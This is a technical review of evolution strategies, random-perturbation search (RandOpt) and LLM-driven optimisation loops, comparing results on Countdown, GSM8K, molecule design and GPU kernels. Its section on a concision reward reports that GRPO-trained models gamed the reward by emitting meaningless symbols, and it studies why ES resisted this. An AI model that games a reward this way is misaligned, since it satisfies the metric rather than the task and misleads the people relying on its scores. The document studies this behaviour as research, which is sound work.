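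In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Most researchers had still expected ES to fail on models this large. The training used only 30 copies of the model per step. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most millions of parameters.

Thirty copies seem too few to estimate the gradient for 3 billion parameters. On a nearly straight slope with d parameters, the direction estimated from N copies has a cosine similarity of about √(N/d) with the true gradient. Here that is about 0.0001, so almost all of each step goes in directions unrelated to the gradient. Even 1,000 such steps on the same slope would raise the similarity only to about 0.003.

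The unrelated movement does little harm if most directions barely affect the score, because ES then has to get only a few important directions roughly right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may be true of language models, but leave the question to future work.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The results for Qwen-2.5-3B were:

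| Training | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% |
| Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO | 43.8% |
| ES | 60.5% |

ES leads GRPO by 28 points but Dr. GRPO by only 17, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on which form of reinforcement learning it is compared with.

The revised paper of February 2026 adds more benchmarks, and on mathematics it claims only that ES is competitive with reinforcement learning. It compares ES with reinforcement learning models that other groups had trained with their own recipes, one of them on different data. ES raised accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model. These two gains are measured against the same models before this training, so they don't show whether ES works better than reinforcement learning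 on these puzzles.

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, found that plain ES did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over several models, ES scored 75.97%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%. They criticise Qiu and colleagues for training on only 200 examples and using all of them at every step. In their own runs, they shuffled a standard training set and used small batches.

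Sun and colleagues were promoting a variant of ES, so they had less reason to tune the plain version well. The variant first moves the weights a short way against the estimated uphill direction. It then estimates the direction again from there and applies the new estimate to the original weights, which is meant to favour broad peaks over narrow ones. The variant averaged 78.27%, about the same as GRPO, while using a tenth of the GPU memory. Plain ES uses equally little memory because it stores no gradients. On school mathematics, the main advantage of ES is therefore its lower memory use.

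### A reward for short answers

The claim that ES leads to less reward hacking comes from an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for being concise. In some GRPO runs, the model exploited the reward by producing a few meaningless symbols instead of words. To prevent this, the researchers gave GRPO, but not ES, a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved.

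They ran each setting four times:

| Method | Weight of KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Exploit seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | no |
| ES, less noise | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
| ES, more noise | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

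The averages leave out the models that used the exploit. ES matched the best reward from GRPO, stayed closer to the base model and varied much less from run to run.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to find an exploit. If a useless but rewarded symbol has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position, it appears in about 5% of 500-token answers. In ES, each copy of the model keeps the same noise for all its answers, so a single lucky token adds little to its score.

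The second explanation is that ES climbs the average score of nearby weights. If an exploit works only for a narrow range of weights, most nearby copies score badly and the average is low. But, as with action noise, averaging also penalises narrow peaks that the designers want, and it doesn't prevent exploits that survive small changes to the weights. An agent that circles a lagoon for points may be an example, since a slightly different circle could still hit the targets.

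The experiment involved one reward and one simple exploit. It supports the claim for fragile exploits of this kind but provides little evidence about faulty programming tests or judges. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their broader idea that ES does well because it smooths a jagged reward surface.

### How common improvements are near the trained weights

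If 30 random directions are enough to make progress, improvements may be common around pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common they are. Let s(θ) be the model's score on a task. They define the solution density for a margin m as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where ε is now normal noise with standard deviation σ, set to 0.005 for these measurements. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and 20 out of 1,000 random copies solve at least 65%. The density for a margin of five points is then about 2%, and it takes about 50 guesses on average to find such a copy. At a density of one in a billion, random guessing is hopeless.

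Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Density increased with model size for every margin they report. Most random changes hurt the smallest models, while many improved the larger ones. Gan and Isola call the first situation a "needle in a haystack", where a search needs gradients or some other guidance, and the second a "thicket", where random guessing is enough.

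A pretrained model is easy to improve on a single task because pretraining maximises performance over a huge mixture of tasks, and the best compromise is rarely best for any one of them. Suppose a model has a single weight x, and its scores on two tasks are −(x − 1)² and −(x + 1)². The sum of the scores peaks at x = 0, where both scores are −1 and each task's own surface still has a slope. Moving to x = 0.5 raises the first score to −0.25 but lowers the second to −2.25.

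The random copies behaved like this example. Gan and Isola scored 500 of them on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and measured

1 − average correlation between the tasks' rankings of the copies.

This measure is 0 if the same copies are best at every task and 1 if a copy's performance on one task doesn't help predict its performance on the others. It rose with model size, so the randomly changed copies of larger models were more specialised.

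They also reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, random changes hardly affected its predictions. After training on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, different random changes produced different plausible continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes could hardly improve its predictions. Varied pretraining therefore seems to matter as well as size.

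### Five thousand guesses and a vote

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of problems from the task.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. For each new problem, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

Unlike ES, RandOpt never moves the model and then searches again from the new position, so all its guesses can run at the same time. On a cluster of 200 processors, a version with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes and brought OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to 70% on Countdown.

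With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, the main comparison allowed the PPO and GRPO models only one attempt per problem, while RandOpt used 50 votes. When PPO, GRPO and ES also used voting, they all reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and the gaps between methods narrowed as training continued.

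RandOpt does much worse if it keeps only the copy with the highest score. One likely reason is that the highest score is partly luck. If 5,000 copies all had a true accuracy of 67% and made independent errors, the highest score among them on a set of 200 problems would still be about 12 points too high.

Answering every problem 50 times takes a lot of compute, so Gan and Isola also trained a single model on the 50 copies' answers. This raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for a vote among all 50 copies. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the search.

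Some of the improvement came from fixing the format of answers, because GSM8K's strict checker rejects a correct number if it isn't in the required place. In one test on the same 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0% of all problems were newly marked correct because the format was fixed, and another 12.3% because the answer itself was corrected. Formatting accounted for about three fifths of these gains, and for a large part of GRPO's gains too.

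Gan and Isola present RandOpt as a way to probe the reward surface, not as a better training method. They conclude that once pretraining has produced a good model, the choice of search method hardly matters for tasks like these. RandOpt fails on untrained networks, and its gains level off when the model or the number of guesses is very large. It may be unable to find skills far beyond those of the base model.

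### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran RandOpt and confirmed that it produces large gains, but they dispute that the gains come from specialised models near the pretrained one. If that explanation were right, a method that cannot reach those models should do worse than RandOpt.

The first experiment changed only part of the network. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% on Countdown before any search and 90.8% with RandOpt in this test. Random changes to just one block recovered much of the gain, and changes to a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

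Next they kept all the weights fixed and changed only the scores that a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. Each member of the new method adds its own list of random numbers to these scores, one per token, and always picks the token with the highest total. The list stays the same at every position and for every problem. If a token's number is 0.5, the member behaves as if that token were 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose number is zero. As in RandOpt, the program tests many members on a small set of problems, and the best 50 vote.

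Dufour and colleagues also tested ordinary majority voting, where the unchanged model answers each problem 50 times with the usual randomness and there is no selection. The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent, were:

| Task | Before | Weight changes | Output biases | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
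| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

The weight search had 5,000 guesses and the output search had 1,000. More guesses helped the weight search, which reached 74.7% on MATH-500 with 1,000 and 80.7% with 5,000. When both methods had 5,000, they were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each was significantly better on three of the other six, and none of the three where the weight search was better was a reasoning task.

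Voting can produce these gains without any expert. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single attempt is usually wrong, but the right answer wins a vote over 50 attempts more than 99% of the time. If a wrong answer is the most common one, voting usually returns that answer.

The improvement depends heavily on the vote. Averaging the weights of 50 selected copies into one model instead gave only 68.4% on Countdown, less than two points above the original model. The copies' random changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so their average is about one seventh as large as a single change. ES also averages random changes, but it repeats the process over many steps.

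Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, majority voting reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt. Selecting members only makes sense if their randomness is fixed. In ordinary sampling, the model makes fresh random choices for every problem, so a lucky run on the selection problems doesn't make success on the next problem more likely.

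A higher score after selection does not always mean a better model, either. On the chemistry task, RandOpt raised the same small model's score to 24.9%, while majority voting stayed below 7%. But RandOpt did this by giving the most common label on 76% of test examples, and giving that label every time would have scored 31.9%.

Dufour and colleagues also tested an image model on data that differed from its training data. Random weight changes improved accuracy by at most one point on the groups the model classified least accurately. Adding random biases to the outputs improved it by 5 to 6 points, and a simple formula that corrects how often the model predicts each class achieved most or all of that gain.

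### What the rebuttal leaves open

These results weaken the claim that RandOpt's gains require specialised models near the pretrained weights, because a frozen model achieves much the same gains. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out such models. Solution density is based on the scores of single copies without voting, while the main comparisons in the rebuttal all use 50 votes. The rebuttal therefore doesn't overturn the measured growth of density with model size, although an "improved" copy may only format its answers better.

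The rebuttal includes a theoretical argument that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the output scores. For small changes, the shift is approximately linear:

output scores at θ + σε ≈ output scores at θ + σJε,

where the matrix J contains the slope of each output score with respect to each weight. With σ = 0.001, the scale of the main experiments, this approximation correctly predicted 90% of the cases where a weight change altered OLMo's preferred token on Countdown. With σ = 0.004 it predicted 47%, and with σ = 0.006 only 25%.

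Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, where the linear argument is likely to be weak, though they used different models. They also tested models up to 32 billion parameters, while the rebuttal's language experiments stop at 7 billion. Larger models could have useful neighbours that random output biases cannot reproduce.

### A search around 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested single copies more directly. For each of 18 language models, they made 300 copies with random weight changes, selected the 20 that scored highest on GSM8K problems, and tested those 20 on other problems. A copy counted as an expert if it still did better than the original model. They found experts for 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the selected copies were experts.

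This is better evidence that improved neighbours exist, because the copies answered new problems without voting. It also shows that such neighbours are more common around some models than others. As with solution density, a higher score could still come partly from better formatting.

Experts were rarer for nine specific behaviours, including answering in French, talking like a pirate and returning only the last word of the input. The search found an expert for at least one behaviour in only 8 of the 18 models.

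To explain the difference, Gröger and colleagues first trained each behaviour in another way. After each layer, they added a learned vector to the hidden state, the list of numbers passed to the next layer, and used the same vectors for every input. On 17 other tasks, models trained this way averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the original models and 74.5% for models trained with LoRA, a common method that trains many more parameters. The result suggests that pretraining had already given the models most of what these tasks require.

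The researchers then rescaled and rotated the learned vectors to see how precise they had to be. At the median, a behaviour kept at least half its gain under rotations of up to 50 degrees. Random search succeeded more often for behaviours that tolerated larger changes. It found an expert for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the most tolerant quarter and for none in the least tolerant quarter.

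A wide target is plausibly easier to hit, but width alone can't explain the successes, because a random direction in a space with 2,000 dimensions would almost never come within 50 degrees of a particular vector. Either random weight changes push the hidden states mainly in a few useful directions, or a much weaker push is enough to count as an improvement.

In another test, the models had to classify lists of made-up words by the remainder when a quantity, such as the number of words or the number of vowels, is divided by three. The learned vectors, which add the same constant push to every input, worked only when a linear formula could already compute the answer from the original model's hidden states. For the number of vowels, they scored 36% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 37% on Llama-3.2-3B, where guessing gives 33%. A large version of LoRA, which can change how the network processes each input,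 reached 52% and 55%.

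## Language models as optimisers that get stuck on one design idea

ES and RandOpt search for better weights, but a language model can also search for solutions with its weights fixed. A program prompts the model for a candidate solution, scores it, adds the candidate and its score to the prompt, and repeats. Developers use this loop to look for faster code, new molecules and mathematical constructions.

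### The neighbourhood a model searches

When a language model does the search, a candidate's neighbours are the candidates the model is likely to write after reading the history. A single step can replace a whole program, so the neighbourhood could be much larger than a hill climber's, but in practice it is limited to the kinds of program the model tends to write.

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on unknown functions. The models saw only the search limits and the scores of earlier points. In one test, the researchers supplied ten random points and asked for five more. Each new proposal was close to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian optimisation, a method that also tries uncertain regions.

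They then compared the models with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the size and shape of its random steps. Each method had 50 evaluations per problem. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Problems | Model did better | CMA-ES did better | Space covered by model | Space covered by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 2 parameters | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, 2 parameters | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
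| Standard benchmark, 5 parameters | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The models did well on the random formulas, which have many good points, and badly on problems where the best point was isolated. They also tended to move in nearly straight lines, while CMA-ES followed a more winding path.

The same pattern appears in code. When Redko and colleagues asked language models for GPU matrix-multiplication programs, three parameter values covered up to 78% of the answers, whatever the input size or sampling temperature. The best values depend on the input size, and the models' usual choices made programs up to 1.76 times slower.

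Changing which candidates the search accepts does little to help a language model that is stuck on one design idea. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), language models tuned the settings of XGBoost, a standard prediction method. Switching from greedy acceptance to simulated annealing changed the average test score by only 0.0001. Annealing can accept worse candidates, but only from those the model generates. A different family of models reached the same ceiling, though, so there may have been little left to gain on this task.

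### Candidates and principles

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, separate a candidate from the principle behind it. A candidate is one concrete solution, and a principle is the design idea that a family of candidates shares. Two programs that divide a calculation in the same way but use different block sizes are separate candidates with the same principle. The model's next proposal then comes from a mixture,

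P(x | H) = Σ P(x | p, H) P(p | H),

where x is a candidate, p is a principle, H is the history, and the sum is over all principles. Principle-level collapse means that P(p | H) has concentrated on a few principles and stopped changing. It resembles entropy collapse in training, but the weights stay fixed. The model can still produce new candidates, because each principle allows many variations.

Nobody can observe P(p | H) directly. Ran and colleagues instead label the best candidates so far and calculate how many principles they effectively contain. If a share πₚ of them has principle p, the effective count is

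N = exp(−Σ πₚ ln πₚ).

When 50 candidates are split evenly between two principles, N is 2. If 49 share one principle and one has the other, N is exp(0.020 + 0.078), or about 1.10, although a plain count of principles would still give 2.

A low count doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a search that has found the best design should concentrate on it. Strong support for collapse therefore requires three conditions:

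- The best result is still far from a known reference solution.
- The effective count is low.
- The score reached a plateau with at least 30% of the evaluations left.

A run with a large gap and only one of the other two usually gets limited support.

### Three tasks and 161 runs

The first task is to write fast GPU programs, called kernels, for four operations used inside language models. The second is to design a molecule, scored out of 5, with five desirable properties, such as being easy to make. The third is to choose five nodes whose average state tracks the average of a 217-node network based on a residence hall.

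| | GPU kernels | Molecules | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label used for the principle | How the program divides the work | Scaffold (the core of rings and links) | Nodes in the chosen sets |
| Candidates labelled | Fastest 10 | Best 50 | Best 50 |
| Reference | Expert kernel | Best from 100 earlier runs, score 4.70 | Best from 100 earlier runs |
| Large gap | At least twice the expert's time | Score below 4.3 | At least twice the reference error |
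| Low effective count | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most about 32 nodes |
| Gain still allowed on a plateau | 10% of the remaining gap | 0.01 | 1% of the error |
| Evaluations | 200 | 5,000 | 10,850 |

Most runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary method in which the model also keeps a written summary of its experience. The counts were:

| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
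|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

Altogether, 78.3% of runs had at least limited support for collapse and 55.3% had strong support.

For each of the four main models, the effective number of scaffolds in the molecule searches fell from about 40 early on to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end, on average. Variety among candidates can be misleading. About 83% of the proposals from GPT-4o, an older model included for comparison, were new molecules, yet in all five runs its ten best molecules shared a single scaffold.

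The written summaries may have narrowed the search further. On the network task, GPT-5.4's summary included the rule "keep 143 fixed", where 143 was one of the nodes.

The kernel results varied greatly between models. Strong support appeared in 17 of 20 runs with GPT-5.4, 15 with Qwen3.5, 10 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6 with Claude Sonnet 5.

PiEvo, another method in the study, keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions. Its best 50 molecules had about 31 effective scaffolds, but varied scaffolds did not guarantee varied ideas. In one run, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts used the same strategy of building large rings. The scores were poor but predictable, so they did little to trigger a revision of the principles.

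### One kernel run, step by step

One of the four operations, MLA decode, computes attention, which combines stored information about earlier tokens to help predict the next one. A simple program goes through the stored values in order. The expert design splits them into chunks, processes the chunks in parallel and merges the results. Chunk i returns its largest attention score mᵢ, the sum lᵢ of exp(score − mᵢ), and the sum oᵢ of the stored values with the same weights. If m is the largest of the mᵢ, the merged result is

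Σ exp(mᵢ − m) oᵢ / Σ exp(mᵢ − m) lᵢ.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Flash had 200 attempts at this operation:

1. In the first 41 attempts, it produced no working kernel with the expert design.
2. Attempt 42 used the expert design but took 1.93 times as long as the run's fastest kernel so far.
3. In the remaining 158 attempts, the model produced only one more working kernel with that design. The faster of the two took 10.8 times as long as the expert's kernel.
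4. The run's fastest kernel used a different design.

By these figures, the fastest kernel at attempt 42 still took at least 5.6 times as long as the expert's. The expert design adds a merging step and a chunk length that needs tuning, so a first version of it can easily be slow.

Claude Sonnet 5 started even further behind in one of its runs on the same operation. Its first kernel with the expert design, at attempt 16, took 3.27 times as long as the run's fastest kernel until then. As in the deceptive maze, the route to the best result began with a worse score. The run then produced 151 more kernels with that design, and the fastest took 14% less time than the expert's.

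Ran and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 kernel runs, in which 186 new designs appeared after the first one:

| First kernel compared with the run's fastest so far | New designs | Never tried again | Median number of later kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 73 | 3% | 59 |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 23% | 5 |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 36% | 1 |

This is a correlation, and designs that start badly may also have less potential. But the expert design started behind in 16 of its 18 first appearances and still produced the run's fastest kernel in 11 of the 18.

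### Making the proposals more varied

Ran and colleagues tried several ways to broaden the search for molecules:

| Method | Runs | Average best score | Effective scaffolds at the end | Strong support for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExLLM, no remedy | 20 | 4.03 | 1.9 | 16 |
| Some proposals ignore earlier candidates | 20 | 4.05 | 2.4 | 14 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15 | 4.09 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Web search | 20 | 4.11 | 4.7 | 9 |
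| Two models propose | 5 | 4.17 | 1.3 | 4 |
| MCCE (several models, one trained during the search) | 5 | 4.29 | 1.7 | 0 |

Of the 65 runs with a remedy, 73.8% had some support for collapse and 53.8% had strong support. Without a remedy, the figures for ExLLM with the four main models on molecules were 95% and 80%. This is a better comparison than the overall figures of 78.3% and 55.3%, which include other tasks and methods. The remedies therefore reduced collapse, as the researchers measured it, but they rarely led to an excellent molecule, with only four of the 65 runs scoring above 4.6.

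The two-model runs combined GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash and did no better than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 4.19. MCCE's results don't strongly support the claim that language models get stuck on one design idea, mainly because MCCE kept improving until late in the budget, although it also ended with few scaffolds.

### Telling the model a better principle

The researchers next gave ExLLM a hint based on the reference solutions. For molecules, it described a promising chemical family without naming a molecule. The average best scores were:

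| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

With the hint, DeepSeek matched the reference score in every run. It could therefore have risen above its earlier plateau with the same budget, which is some of the best evidence that narrowing can be harmful. But Qwen's average fell slightly even when it had the hint from the start, so late timing can't explain every failure. On the network task, a hint given after 40% of the budget had been used reduced Qwen's average error by 53%, DeepSeek's by 33% and GPT-5.4's by 27%, but did not help Sonnet.

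For kernels, there were three levels of hint. The first warned that searches tend to settle too early and asked for a fundamentally different design. The second described the expert design, and the third added an outline of how to implement it. The researchers compared each hinted run with a matching run without a hint, counting changes in speed of more than about 5%:

| Hint | From the start: faster / slower | Average speed-up | After narrowing: faster / slower | Average speed-up |
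|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 28 / 12 | 1.17 | 12 / 10 | 1.11 |
| Expert design | 14 / 21 | 0.83 | 13 / 9 | 1.01 |
| Design and outline | 20 / 15 | 1.07 | 16 / 8 | 0.99 |

A speed-up below 1 means that hinted runs were slower on average. Surprisingly, the general warning given at the start did best. If the warning had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time, and this is one of six comparisons, so the result needs repeating. The more specific hints led models to use the expert design more often, but not necessarily to implement it well.

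### How far to trust the diagnosis

The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and figures such as 55.3% depend on that choice. Of 82 ExLLM kernel runs, 49 met all three conditions at the standard settings. The count rises to 55 if only 20% of the budget must remain at the plateau, and falls to 36 if 50% must remain. Collapse is common at all of these settings.

The references may not be the best possible solutions, but a better reference would only widen the gap. A more serious problem is that the molecule and network references are the best results from 100 runs. A single run would usually fall short of that even if it never got stuck.

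Two easier tasks served as negative controls. One was a dolphin social network with only 557,845 possible sets of four nodes, so the researchers could check them all. ExLLM's average errors were within 5% of the optimum. The other was RMSNorm, a simple GPU operation for which every run produced a kernel at least twice as fast as the expert's. Searches on both tasks narrowed and stopped improving early, but none counted as collapsed.

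These controls show that successful searches normally narrow too. They don't test whether narrowing causes poor results, because the diagnosis excludes any run that ends near its reference. A researcher working on an open problem may also have no reference, and so no way to tell a harmful plateau from a finished search.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Language models have also found new results by this kind of search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes programs, scores them automatically and keeps promising ones in a database for later prompts. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

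AlphaEvolve's database is designed to keep different kinds of programs available. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it uses techniques such as MAP-Elites and "islands" (separate populations) to balance variety against score.

AlphaEvolve's discoveries show that such searches don't always get stuck, but they don't establish that the archive is the reason, because people also helped to shape the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and reward surfaces guided it towards valid solutions.

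*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system with islands and a MAP-Elites archive. Its prompts include other solutions as inspiration, and it explores more when progress stalls. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. In ablations, which remove parts of the system to measure their effect, no single component fully explained the best results. Diversity therefore seems to help in combination with careful refinement, but the evidence doesn't isolate its contribution.

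Outside information can help more than it did in Ran and colleagues' web-search test. In an ablation from *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), adding research from outside sources raised the best score on a circle-packing problem from 2.735 to 2.981. On a molecular prediction task, the gain was smaller, from 0.797 to 0.815. Useful methods may be easier to find for a well-studied problem like circle packing.

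*KernelFoundry* (2026) argues that its archive of GPU kernels cannot collapse because each cell evolves independently. But kernels in different cells can still share a principle if the archive doesn't sort kernels by that principle, just as PiEvo's many scaffolds shared one strategy.

Many of the edits made by systems with archives are also small. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including one with a MAP-Elites-style archive. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of edit. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

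Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score of the full run. Ordinary tuning could therefore have replaced much of the later search on these problems.

More exploration doesn't guarantee a better result either. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that agents in machine-learning competitions settled on refining one approach sooner than human competitors. But in its comparison of search strategies with one model on three tasks, greedy search achieved the largest improvements, although evolutionary and tree search kept producing novel ideas for longer. Redko and colleagues saw a similar problem with tree search, which covered up to 99% of the search space but rarely refined the promising regions it found.
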